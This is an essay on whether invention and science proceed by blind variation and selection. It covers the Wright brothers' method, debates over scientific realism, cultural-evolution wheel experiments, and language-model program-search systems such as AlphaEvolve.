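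The Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* raises the objection to Drexler that variation happens in the genome, not in the body. A fragile machine could evolve if small changes to its instructions usually produced another workable machine. Suppose an engineer writes a program that calculates every other dimension of an aeroplane from its wingspan. A blind change to the wingspan then alters all the parts in step. Coordinated change therefore does not always need a mind at the moment of change, although somebody had to understand aeroplanes well enough to write the program.

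Designers can also keep a design that does not work yet. Drexler remarks that an intermediate design can be "fertile" as a concept even when it would be a poor machine. In 1799 Sir George Cayley described an aircraft with fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion. Nobody flew a successful powered version for over a century. A species that needed a missing organ to survive would die out in one generation, but Cayley's idea lasted on paper until inventors had light petrol engines.

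Researchers can also borrow solutions from other designs. Animals, unlike bacteria, seldom exchange genes across species, so a bat cannot take feathers from a bird. But the engineer Octave Chanute strengthened his biplane glider with the Pratt truss, a framework of struts and diagonals that engineers had developed for bridges, and the Wright brothers used his arrangement in all their early aircraft. *Flying bicycles*, a study of how the brothers reasoned, describes how they also used their own understanding of wings to develop a theory of propellers.

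Designers' remaining advantage is that they can test one part at a time, as an engineer does by removing a wing and measuring it. Natural selection acts on whole animals, so a wolf with excellent eyes and a weak heart dies young and doesn't pass on its eyesight. Sexual reproduction helps by putting the same gene into many different animals, but this takes generations.

### The Wright brothers

The early history of flight allows a rare comparison between inventors who tested whole machines and inventors who tested parts. In *The Invention of the Airplane*, Gary Bradshaw and Marsha Lienert (1991) collected records of 85 gliders and powered aircraft from 1809 to 1909, which were most of the well-documented attempts. Inventors built at least 100 designs between Cayley's 1799 description and the 1909 Reims air show, where several practical aircraft flew.

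Most inventors built a complete craft and then tested how far it would fly. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, spent £20,000 on a four-ton steam-powered aeroplane. In 1894 it rose two feet, broke a guard rail and never ran again. Chanute built a glider with six pairs of movable wings and rearranged them until it flew 82 feet, with five pairs in front and one behind. After he added another surface above the wings, it flew 188 feet. Of the 39 craft that inventors other than the Wrights had tested by 1906, only four flew further than 300 feet, whereas the Wrights were making flights of 24 miles by 1905.

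Bradshaw and Lienert list nine features that early designers varied, such as the number of wings, their shape and the position of the tail. Multiplying the options gives

80 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 20 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 12,960,000 designs.

If inventors could judge each feature separately, they would have only 80 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 20 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 126 options to test. But they can't do this in a field trial. When a glider flies 80 feet, its builder cannot tell whether the second wing, the tail or the breeze was responsible.

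The Wrights divided the problem by function into lift to overcome the aeroplane's weight, thrust to overcome drag, and control by the pilot. They started with control. In 1899 they built a kite with a five-foot wingspan and found that they could stop it rolling by twisting its wings, a method they kept in every aircraft through 1909. In 1900 they built a glider, flew it mostly as an unmanned kite with the twisting controls tied off, and measured its pull with a spring balance. It gave far less lift than they expected, and so did the 1901 glider, even though its wings had the curve that the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal recommended. On the way home Wilbur told Orville that nobody would fly for fifty years.

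Between September and November 1901 the Wrights made three instruments for measuring lift, whereas an inventor following the usual method would have built another glider. One instrument was mounted on a bicycle and the other two were wind tunnels. With the second tunnel they measured the lift and drag of fifty wing designs in three weeks and found one far more efficient than those on their gliders. They applied what they had learned to their 1902 glider. They then worked out that a propeller is a wing that moves in a circle, returned to the tunnel to find good propeller shapes, and flew their powered aircraft in 1903. They had built one kite and three gliders before it, over about four years.

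After considering other explanations, Bradshaw and Lienert give most of the credit to the Wrights' method. Many of the rivals also worked in teams and were short of money, and several were skilled at building light, strong craft. The Wrights' attention to active control set them apart, but that does not explain their progress on wings and propellers. Their conclusion is plausible, though Bradshaw and Lienert are looking back from one winner, and one of a hundred inventors was bound to be quickest. Still, luck is a poor explanation for a series in which nearly every craft flew further than the last. After the Wrights published the details of their control system in 1906, other inventors copied the important features, and several had caught up by 1909. The designs of 1909 are therefore weak evidence that separate efforts converge.

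The method works best when the parts do not affect one another much. Bradshaw and Lienert expected it to suit complex programs with a separate module for each function, such as speech recognisers. Developers later got better results by training a single network on the whole task.

Vincenti treats a wind-tunnel test as small-scale selection. On his account, the Wrights' fifty wings were variants, and the brothers used the tunnel to select one. Bradshaw and Lienert concede much of this. The Wrights had little aerodynamic theory to guide their choice of shapes, so their wing tests were themselves a search among designs, though a much smaller one. They had also inherited the division into functions from Cayley. The brothers used knowledge to decide where to search, then searched there largely by trial and error.

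Vincenti ends *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* with a general model of technological change by variation and selection. He later applied it to retractable landing gear in a 1994 article, which AcaWiki's *The retractable airplane landing gear and the Northrop "anomaly"* summarises. Retractable wheels now seem the obvious way to reduce drag, and historians had treated the Northrop company's preference for fixed wheels as an oddity. Vincenti found that other manufacturers were also trying various coverings for their wheels, and that textbook writers were unsure which approach was best. He called such variation "unforesighted" instead of blind, because engineers can have good reasons for what they try and still be unable to tell what will succeed.

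### What remains in dispute

Both sides can accept this history. The philosopher Davide Vecchi, in *Epistemological Prospects of Evolutionary Models of the Growth of Knowledge*, defends Campbell but grants that research differs from mutation. After a million mutations the next one is no more likely to help, whereas researchers learn from failures and make better guesses. Vecchi attributes this improvement to knowledge that earlier selection produced. He also reports Campbell's view that variants "could be by chance and the process would still work". On this view, guidance makes research faster and less wasteful but is not essential.

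The difference in speed is too large to ignore when making a forecast. Inventors built about a hundred aircraft designs in 110 years. At that rate, they would have needed about 14 million years to build every design on Bradshaw and Lienert's list. A purely blind search might still have succeeded eventually, but nobody could have counted on that happening within the lifetime of our species. The claim that a field need only keep trying to succeed is therefore plausible only for fields that can narrow the search.

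The two sides still disagree partly about which cause deserves the credit. Campbell's defenders ask where the knowledge that narrows the search came from, while his critics ask what it does once people have it. Historians could know every step the Wrights took and still disagree about this. Evidence can settle how good researchers' guesses are, though the answer may differ between familiar and new problems. The Wrights consulted the best figures of the day, but their first two gliders disappointed them and they had to revise the published tables of lift. Vecchi quotes Campbell's own warning that such inherited assumptions are "approximate truths about past worlds", and researchers who share a mistaken one will all search in the wrong place.

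## Whether inquiry has a fixed end point

Whether research has a fixed end point is a separate question from whether researchers search blindly or with guidance. Popper and Toulmin both described science as a process of selection, but they disagreed about whether it has such an end point. Someone who regards research as guided design can also hold that designers keep improving on what they have without approaching a final theory. Most philosophers who argue about this are concerned with convergence on truth, and an argument against that may have little bearing on whether researchers converge on designs that work.

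### Peirce's final opinion

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the classic account of an end point in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). He defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and reality as whatever that opinion describes.

Peirce's example was the speed of light. Some astronomers estimated it from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, while physicists timed light on the ground with spinning wheels and mirrors. Hippolyte Fizeau's figure in 1849 was about 313,000 kilometres per second, roughly 4.4% above the modern value of 299,792. Léon Foucault's in 1862 was 298,000, which was about 0.6% too low. In 1879, the year after Peirce's paper, Albert Michelson obtained 299,910, which was about 0.04% too high. Peirce expected the answers to every clear question to converge like this if people investigated it for long enough.

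Peirce did not say how long inquiry would take to reach its end point, so his account can't be used to predict a date. He allowed that people might postpone agreement indefinitely, and that everyone might even accept a false opinion for as long as the human race lasted. The opinion would still be false, he held, because another species that took up the inquiry would eventually reach a different answer. He therefore distinguished convergence on agreement from convergence on truth.

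If truth is defined as the final opinion, it is trivial that inquiry would end in truth. The substantial claim is that there would be a single final opinion, which Peirce described as a hope. That hope is reasonable for the speed of light, but less so for facts that left no trace. Peirce raised this objection himself and replied that nobody can say which questions will stay unanswered, since people had only recently learned what stars are made of. His reply is a fair reason to avoid pessimism, but it doesn't show that every question would be answered. *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion* (Atkins, 2018) notes that Peirce later defined truth as what people would believe if they could work out the right method of inquiry. That definition is easier to defend, but we can infer even less from it about what actual researchers will come to believe.

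### The miracle argument

Scientific realists believe that the best current theories are at least roughly true, including the parts about things nobody can see, such as electrons. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the most influential argument for this view. He argued that physicists' theories are probably roughly true because they lead to a great many correct predictions. We should expect that success if the theories are roughly true, but it would be an astonishing coincidence if they were badly wrong.

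Many realists add that successive theories get closer to the truth, and they support this by showing that a new theory often contains the old one as a special case. In Newton's physics, the momentum of an aeroplane is its mass times its speed. In Einstein's, the same product is multiplied by

1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the aeroplane's speed and c is the speed of light. At 60 metres per second this factor exceeds 1 by about two parts in a hundred trillion. Newton's formula looks like a very good approximation to Einstein's, as it should if physicists are closing in on something.

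Van Fraassen replied that the success of current theories is no miracle, because scientists have discarded the unsuccessful ones. Other critics doubted that theories have been converging on anything.

### Kuhn on progress without a goal

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, argued that most scientists work within a paradigm, a shared framework of theory, methods and model solutions. In a scientific revolution, they replace one paradigm with another. The winners then write the textbooks, so the change is bound to look like progress to their students. Kuhn accepted that this makes a scientist rather like a character in Orwell's *1984*.

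But Kuhn thought the progress was real. Scientists are reluctant to adopt a new paradigm unless it solves some well-known problem that the old one could not and keeps most of the old one's solutions. Over time they therefore solve more problems, and do so more precisely, although they lose some solutions. This gives Kuhn the kind of standard that Campbell found missing from Toulmin's example of the Romance languages.

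Kuhn gave up the idea that scientists are approaching "some one full, objective, true account of nature". He compared science to evolution as Darwin described it, in which natural selection produced organs as refined as the eye and the hand without a plan. One of his reasons for giving up the idea was that theories about what the world contains don't change in a consistent direction. Aristotle thought a falling stone moved naturally, with nothing pulling it. Newton explained its fall by a force. In Einstein's general relativity, free fall is again natural and needs no force, so in this respect Einstein is closer to Aristotle than to Newton.

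Kuhn admitted he could not say what the world must be like for scientists to keep producing better instruments for solving problems. A realist would say the miracle argument explains this. Still, if Kuhn is right, a field can improve for centuries without converging on truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*, he turned towards a fully evolutionary philosophy of science late in his career.

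### Laudan's list

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) that history contradicts the miracle argument. He listed twelve theories that were once successful but whose central objects, as far as anyone can now tell, do not exist. These objects include phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off; caloric, a fluid supposed to be heat; and the ether, a medium supposed to carry light waves. Laudan reasoned that a theory cannot be roughly true if nothing like its central object exists. If there were no genes, for instance, genetics would not be roughly true however well it predicted.

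True theories have also gone long periods without success. Theories of the atom did badly for much of the time that theories of the ether did well. Geologists made little use of Alfred Wegener's idea that continents move until the 1960s, about half a century after he proposed it. Until then, they did successful work on the assumption that continents stay put.

Many philosophers also conclude that, since so many successful theories turned out to be false, ours probably will too. They call this argument the pessimistic induction. Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, shows that it works without assuming that current theories are right and judging the old ones by them. Successive theories of heat or light contradict one another, so at most one in each series can be true. Most of them were therefore successful but false, whichever one is right.

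The strength of this argument depends on how typical the twelve theories are. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose central objects exist, there were about six successful theories whose central objects do not. He had not counted, and he said a proper test would need a much wider search of the historical record. He also stressed that he had not refuted realism, only shown that its defenders had yet to make their case. The list shows that success does not guarantee truth, but it is weak evidence about how often successful theories are true.

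### Two realist replies

Realists have tried to shorten the list by counting only theories that predicted something new. People can easily adjust a theory to fit what they already know, so a theory's success in fitting known facts is not much of a coincidence. The crystal spheres of ancient astronomers and the four humours of physicians probably predicted nothing new, so they would come off the list.

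The ether theory of light made a successful new prediction. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted an account of light as waves in the ether to a competition at the French Academy of Sciences. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, calculated that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a round disc. Light passing every point on the disc's edge travels the same distance to the centre, so the waves arrive in step and reinforce one another. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot. Laudan remarks that if this does not count as success, nothing does. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin, who defends the appeal to new predictions at length, accepts that they cannot show how accurate a theory is. Stanford answers that "some" accuracy is too little to be worth defending, since the phlogiston theory had some as well.

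The other reply, which Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos have developed, is that the parts of a false theory that produced its successes were true. Psillos's best example comes from the caloric theory. Newton had calculated the speed of sound in air, but his formula gives about 280 metres per second at freezing point and the measured speed is 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace realised that a sound wave warms the air as it compresses it, and passes too quickly for the heat to escape. This makes the air springier, and the formula becomes

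speed = √(γ × pressure ÷ density).

Here γ is the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume. It is about 1.4 for air, and 280 × √1.4 is 331. Laplace thought that compression warmed the air by squeezing caloric out of it, but his calculation depends only on the warming and the lack of time for heat to escape, both of which physicists still accept.

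This answers Laudan well in the case of sound. Stanford objects that scientists cannot pick out the true parts of a theory while they are still using it. Antoine Lavoisier wrote that one could hardly think about heat without supposing a special fluid. James Clerk Maxwell argued that when energy passes from one body to another it must be somewhere in between, so there must be a material medium to hold it. Both thought the part that later physicists threw out was indispensable. Present-day physicists may be just as wrong about which parts of their theories are responsible for those theories' success.

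In *How to Remain (Reasonably) Optimistic*, John Worrall takes the realist's side and thinks that a theory's mathematical structure lasts. Fresnel based his equations for reflected light on the ether, and they survive in modern physics. Stanford's counterexample is Francis Galton's law of inheritance, by which two parents contribute half of a person's heredity, four grandparents a quarter, eight great-grandparents an eighth, and so on. The fractions still predict averages in some populations, but geneticists no longer think they describe how inheritance works.

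Stanford's objection seems right when the question is which parts of today's physics to trust. It is weaker against the claim that science accumulates truths, because science could do so even if nobody could tell at the time which beliefs would last.

None of this does much damage to convergence on a working design. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used the caloric theory to argue that there is a limit to how efficient any heat engine can be, and that it depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In modern terms,

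maximum efficiency = 1 − cold temperature ÷ hot temperature,

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 150°C and releases it at 30°C can turn at most 1 − 303 ÷ 423, or about 28%, of the heat into work. Engineers still use Carnot's limit, although they have long since given up his theory of heat.

### Theories nobody has thought of

Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, gives another argument against realism. Scientists often accept a theory because it is the only one left after they have eliminated its rivals. This method is sound only if the true theory was among the candidates, because selection can only favour a theory that someone has proposed.

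A simple piece of mathematics shows that many theories can always fit the same data. Suppose three measurements lie on the line y = x, at x = 1, 2 and 3. They also lie on every curve of the form

y = x + k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3),

whatever number k is, because the added term is zero at all three points. If a fourth measurement gives y = 4 at x = 4, it rules out every curve in this family except the straight line. But the researcher can add a factor of (x − 4) and get a new family that fits all four points.

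In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Stanford accepts that this proves little about real science, where theories are seldom curves. He relies on history instead. When physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's and on to Einstein's, the evidence for each theory also supported later ones that nobody had yet imagined. Similarly, the biologist August Weismann argued in 1892 that muscle cells and skin cells must contain different hereditary material because they have such different properties, and he called this conclusion "inevitable". He had eliminated the alternatives he could think of, but these did not include the correct explanation, which is that nearly all the cells in a body carry the same DNA and differ because different genes are active in them.

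Kitcher responds to such worries by arguing that scientists should keep a well-supported theory until someone produces an actual rival. That is sensible advice about what to work on, but Weismann could have said the same. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, report that Juha Saatsi finds little new in Stanford's argument, since it combines the pessimistic induction with the old point that data can fit several theories. Michael Devitt replies that scientists' methods have improved, so past failures of imagination are a poor guide to the present. This is probably the best reply, but it needs evidence that scientists have become better at thinking of alternatives, not only at testing them.

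Stanford's point also applies to designs, but it matters less there. If there is a better wing that no engineer has thought of, the present wing is not the best one, but it still flies. The argument counts against the claim that research finds the correct design, but not against the weaker claim that research finds one that works.

### Whether a different physics could have succeeded

In *How inevitable are the results of successful science?* (2000), Ian Hacking asks whether any successful investigation of a subject we have studied would have to contain our correct results, at least implicitly. He presents the case for each answer and deliberately does not choose between them. The physicist Sheldon Glashow thinks that intelligent aliens would have arrived at much the same physics. The sociologist Andrew Pickering argues that physicists could have been just as successful without quarks, the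 particles that make up protons, if they had kept using older instruments and asked different questions.

Nobody can rerun the history of physics, but quantum mechanics offers a hint of the answer. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg proposed a theory of the atom that used tables of numbers, and in 1926 Erwin Schrödinger proposed one that used waves. The theories looked entirely different, but Schrödinger soon showed that they gave the same results. This supports Glashow's view, although both men had much the same training and the same data.

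Louis de Broglie presented a third approach in 1927, and David Bohm completed it in 1952. In their theory, every particle has a definite position at all times and a wave steers it. The theory makes the same predictions as the standard one for ordinary quantum experiments, but it describes a very different world. If physicists had developed de Broglie's idea first, they might well have kept it. Any successful physics would probably have to predict the same experimental results as ours, but it might describe what electrons are doing differently. Convergence on working predictions could then be close to inevitable, although the account of the world that physicists settled on would depend partly on the accident of who published first.

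### When to give up an idea

Selection requires researchers to discard ideas, and they may discard the right one. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher and a colleague of Popper's, tried in 1970 to say when researchers should give up on an idea. He thought scientists judge research programmes, each with a core idea that its supporters refuse to abandon and a belt of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. A programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which prove correct, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

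One of Laudan's examples is a theory that failed for most of the nineteenth century. In 1815 William Prout, an English physician, suggested that all atoms consist of hydrogen atoms, so the weight of any atom should be a whole number of hydrogen weights. Chlorine's weight is about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples, but chemists purified their chlorine and the figure hardly changed. In the early twentieth century, scientists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom. About 76% have a weight of 35 and 24% a weight of 37, which gives an average of about 35.5. Prout's core idea was close to the truth, since the nucleus of a hydrogen atom is a proton and every other nucleus contains several protons.

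A chemist who gave up on Prout's hypothesis in 1860 would have had good reasons but been wrong. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so he did not say that scientists must abandon one. Paul Feyerabend objected that this left Lakatos with no rule at all. Such a standard has practical force only with a time limit, and any limit is arbitrary. If it is reasonable to wait ten years for a programme to recover, it is hard to see why waiting eleven would be unreasonable. Lakatos answered that people may stick with a failing programme as long as they admit it is failing, but that journals may reject their papers and funders may refuse them money. This answer gives up on a rule for individuals. It also makes recovery less likely, because researchers without money or journals have little chance to make new predictions.

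Feyerabend seems to be right that there is no such rule. But a field may not need one if its members disagree. Kuhn noted in a 1969 postscript that scientists who share values apply them differently, so some persist with an idea after others have left it, which spreads the risk across the community. A discarded idea also survives in print, as Cayley's aeroplane did, and someone can take it up again. Discarding an idea early therefore more often delays it than loses it permanently, though the delay can be long. Prout's idea took about a century to recover, and AI researchers largely abandoned neural networks, which most current AI systems use, before returning to them.

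## How blind the search is: experiments and measures

Philosophers have mostly argued about blindness from examples, such as Le Verrier's planets and the Wright brothers' wings. An example can show that an inventor knew some things and not others, but both sides already accept that. Finding out how much each matters requires measuring them, or running the same search with the knowledge or the selection removed, and psychologists and computer scientists have tried both.

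### Simonton's score for an idea

Simonton describes an idea by three numbers, each between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the probability that a person thinks of the idea straight away. The second, u, is how useful it turns out to be. The third, v, is how much the person knew about its usefulness before trying it, from 0 for complete ignorance, through about 0.5 for an educated guess, to 1 for full expertise. "Sighted" is his word for the opposite of blind, and he measures how sighted an idea is by

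s = p × u × v.

Suppose a designer tries an unusual wing that she had a 0.1 chance of thinking of at the outset. Its usefulness turns out to be 0.9, and she had a hunch that it might be good, so v is 0.5. Then s = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045, which is close to the blind end of the scale. A mathematician who solves a quadratic equation with the textbook formula scores 1 on all three numbers, so s is 1.

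The score gives awkward results in some cases. If the designer starts with the obvious wing (p = 0.9), has a similar hunch about it (v = 0.5) and finds it nearly useless (u = 0.1), s is again 0.045, so the score doesn't distinguish an inspired long shot from a routine failure. And when she dismisses a shape because she knows it will fail, u is zero and so is s, although her knowledge has guided her perfectly. Simonton regards this case as trivial, but people who think research is guided would say that ruling out bad options is much of what expertise is for. He now measures blindness by v alone, which works better. Both wings then count as half blind, which seems right because she knew equally little about each, and the dismissed shape counts as not blind at all.

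Critics have objected more to the theory behind the numbers. Simonton scores creativity as

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v),

which is about 0.41 for the unusual wing. An idea whose usefulness its author fully knew in advance scores zero, so it is true by definition that highly creative ideas are largely blind. He concedes that this can look like a tautology. He also lists so many ways of producing blind ideas that the theory can seem impossible to refute. Some psychologists escape his conclusion by leaving usefulness out of the definition of creativity, and one compared an earlier version of the theory to a "conventional religious faith".

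In reply, Simonton predicts that people searching blindly should produce many more ideas than they use, and that their later ideas should be no better on average than earlier ones, so they will sometimes return to an idea they had put aside. Picasso's sketches for his painting *Guernica* show both patterns. The theory would be false as a general account if highly creative people usually got their best ideas at the first attempt. That is a fair test, but it needs a large, representative sample of well-documented cases, not just a few famous ones.

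### The Price equation

The American scientist George Price published an equation in 1970 that applies to a whole population. It splits any change in the average score into a part due to selection and a part due to changes that people make while copying:

change in mean = [covariance of copies and score + mean of (copies × change in copying)] ÷ mean number of copies.

The covariance is positive when people copy the better designs more often than the worse ones.

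Suppose three designs score 1, 2 and 3, so the mean is 2. Engineers ignore the worst, copy the middle one once and copy the best twice, and each engineer adds 0.5 to the score while copying. The new designs score 2.5, 3.5 and 3.5. Their mean is 3.17, a rise of 1.17. If the engineers had copied exactly, the scores would have been 2, 3 and 3, with a mean of 2.67, so selection accounts for 0.67 of the rise. The equation gives the same figure. The mean number of copies is 1, and the covariance is

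[(−1 × −1) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1)] ÷ 3 = 0.67.

The other 0.5 comes from the engineers' changes.

This gives a rough test for blindness. Blind changes to an already fairly good design will harm it more often than they help, so they should make the second part zero or negative. If the second part is clearly positive, the people making the changes probably had some idea of what would work. Gabora in effect claims that the second part is much the larger of the two in human culture.

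The equation cannot settle the argument alone, because it is true whatever happens, and how it divides improvement between selection and copying depends on what we count. If an engineer sketches ten changes, throws away nine and builds the tenth, her improvement falls under copying when we count finished designs, but much of it falls under selection when we count sketches. Campbell's point about trials in the head therefore applies to the experiments too.

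### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and three colleagues, including Robert Boyd, tested whether people can improve a machine without understanding it. The machine was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. The wheel speeds up more easily when the weights are close to the hub. It also gets a better start when the top or right-hand weight sits further out, making the wheel heavier on its upper right side. These two effects conflict, so the fastest wheel is a compromise between them.

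The 140 participants worked in 28 chains of five. Each person had five trials and could see the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Participants' pay depended on their own results and on those of the next person in the chain.

In half the chains, participants passed on only wheels. People in the first generation averaged 123.6 metres per hour on their last trial, or about 29 seconds per metre. The average rose by about 5.4 metres per hour with each generation and reached 145.7 in the fifth, or about 25 seconds per metre. The best possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first generation's speed and the maximum.

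After the trials, each participant looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair was faster, or that there was no difference. The first generation averaged 4.60 correct answers and the fifth 4.47, while guessing would average 3.3. The wheels had become much faster, but the last participants in the chains understood them no better than the first.

In the other 14 chains, each participant also wrote a short theory for the next participant. The wheels improved at about the same rate, and understanding again hardly changed. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 15 received one about keeping the weights near the hub, 17 one about making the wheel lopsided, 6 both ideas and 18 something irrelevant. Those who inherited one correct idea mostly built wheels that fitted it, so they explored only part of the range of designs. They did better on the test questions about that idea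 and worse on questions about the other.

This is good evidence that a design can improve while understanding stays the same, but much weaker evidence that people searched blindly. From early on, participants favoured wheels that were balanced or heavy on the upper right, so they had useful hunches. The chains also ruled out selection between people, since everyone except the last had exactly one successor, however good their wheels were. Any selection happened when a participant chose which earlier wheel to build on.

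### Replies from Lyon and Gothenburg

François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, and his colleagues doubted the test of understanding. He explains in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, his account of their work, that the answer "no difference" was always wrong. Participants who assumed that the three answers were equally common would choose it about a third of the time and lose those points. This would lower everyone's score, but it doesn't easily explain why scores stayed flat. If people wasted a third of their answers in every generation, a real gain of three points would still appear as a gain of two. The test's length may matter more, because ten questions are too few to detect small gains.

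The Lyon group built a copy of the wheel and wrote two new tests. Each test had 24 questions with four possible answers, none of them "no difference", so someone guessing would get about 6 right. The group also tested a control group who had never used the wheel. In this experiment, understanding rose over the generations along with speed.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version, run in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. One group repeated the original procedure, another had to explain their reasoning during the trials, and a third passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. The wheels got faster in all three groups, by about 0.9 metres per hour per trial overall, and neither change made a clear difference. Passing on the best wheels should strengthen selection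 between generations, but with only six chains in each group the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Scores on the original ten-question test did not correlate with wheel speed. But the researchers also marked each participant's written theory out of 4, and these marks rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four generations. Higher marks correlated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare wheels that other people had built. That criticism is reasonable, but some of the rise in theory marks may be due to copying rather than better understanding, because each participant had read the previous person's theory.

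None of these three experiments shows what understanding contributes. If speed and understanding rise together, people may be building faster wheels because they understand them, or they may be learning from the faster wheels they happen to build.

### Removing the pattern

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, dealt with this problem by giving some participants a task with nothing to understand. They recruited 450 people online and ran 30 chains of five people in each of three conditions. In the first, people adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. In the second, they moved four sliders without being told about a wheel, but each setting paid the same as the matching wheel. In the third, the researchers shuffled the payments at random among all 20,736 settings, so the payment for one setting gave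 no clue to any other.

People in the third condition could only find good settings by chance and keep them, but their average payment still rose by about 1.3 pence per generation, out of a maximum of 40 pence per trial. The average rose by 1.6 pence for people with the ordinary sliders and 1.2 pence for those with the visible wheel, and these rates are too close to tell apart. But people who had a pattern to learn earned about 11 pence more than those who did not, and they were ahead from the first generation.

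Much of that lead was probably accidental, because many people began by setting all the sliders at equal distances, perhaps because it looked tidy, and balanced settings happened to pay 22.6 pence on average, against 8.4 for other settings. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with another 450 people. They made one weight twice as heavy as the others and paid for the slowest wheel that would still roll down, which removed the advantage of balanced settings.

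In the second experiment, having a pattern to learn was worth about 3.9 pence. Chains without one gained just under a penny per generation through luck and retention, so the pattern was worth about four generations of those gains. Most of the benefit came in the first three generations. After that, people who followed the pattern were working among settings at which the wheel would not roll, and they understood the sliders too vaguely to get past those settings. Watching the wheel gave no measurable advantage over using the sliders in either experiment.

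Saral and colleagues probably give causal reasoning too much credit for the benefit. On a real wheel, moving one weight by one notch often changes the speed only slightly, so the neighbours of a good setting tend to be good as well. Someone who understood nothing about the wheel would benefit from this by making small blind changes to the best setting so far. Shuffling removed this similarity between neighbours along with the pattern, so a small change to a good setting was no longer especially likely to give another good one. The experiment therefore probably overstates what reasoning adds and understates what blind variation and selection can do on an ordinary problem.

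Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Cultural evolution* (2021) discusses a study of what hunters among the Hadza, one of the last foraging peoples, know about the mechanics of their bows. The results suggest that people can develop a sophisticated technology without fully understanding why it works.

### Programs that search with a language model

Computer scientists can remove one part of a search program and leave everything else as it was, which is hard to do with people. Several groups have built programs in which a language model proposes changes and an automatic test selects among them. A language model is a system that learns from huge amounts of text and can write computer code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe one of these search programs, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any candidate.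 AlphaEvolve gives some of the better candidates to the language model to revise, scores the new versions, and repeats the process.

The selection here is cumulative, as in biology, but the variation is guided. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to a large set of mathematical problems, stresses that the changes are "not random character flips". The model bases them on the logic of the earlier programs and on advice from the human user. A random change to one character would usually stop a program from running, so this guidance saves many trials.

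Some of these programs also keep variety on purpose. *RadonBench* (2026) describes an archive that keeps programs for their behavior as well as their scores. A program that works in an unusual way can then stay in the archive alongside a higher-scoring one, which should help the search leave a local peak.

### Removing the selection

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested how much cumulative selection contributes. It compared three methods on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an open program much like AlphaEvolve, which ran for 500 to 800 rounds. The second repeatedly gave the language model the same request, without its earlier attempts, and kept the best answer at the end. The third gave the model a random sample of earlier programs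 that had run without errors, regardless of their scores.

The second method matched ShinkaEvolve on two problems and beat it on two others. The third matched it on two and beat it on four. So on these problems, one-off selection from several hundred informed guesses often did as well as cumulative selection. The test was still needed to identify which guess to keep.

There are reasons for caution. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each problem, and *TurboEvolve* (2026) warns that results vary so much between runs that checking whether an improvement is real is expensive. One of the nine problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. Neither simple method got beyond 438, and ShinkaEvolve reached only 402. AlphaEvolve had found 593, probably with far more money and more expert advice.

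Earlier attempts also mattered more on some tasks than on others. Across ten machine-learning competitions, independent guesses matched AIDE, a program designed for such contests, in only two, while the method that showed the model a sample of its earlier programs matched it in six. That method did not favour high-scoring programs, so its advantage presumably came from giving the model something to build on.

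*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) compares ways of choosing which program to change next. Random search did worst. Hill climbing, which keeps building on the best program so far, improved quickly and then stalled, as we would expect on a landscape with many local peaks. Giving better programs a higher chance of being chosen worked best. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tests the parts of a similar system and attributes its performance more to their combination than to any single part.

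These findings may be compatible. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve is less efficient because it often makes small edits where the simpler methods write a whole new program, and because its strict sequence of steps can commit it to a poor line of search. If so, selection among parents helps a program that works by small edits, but a good language model can sometimes do without selection by writing new programs from scratch. Keeping a single program can also be enough. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026), a single script that kept only its best program and called the language model once per round broke ten public records for $28.

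### Changing the knowledge

All the methods in these comparisons used a language model, so the comparisons measure what selection adds to informed guesses. They do not measure how much worse the search would be with blind guesses. Campbell would also have pointed out that the model learned from text written by people whose ideas had survived earlier trials.

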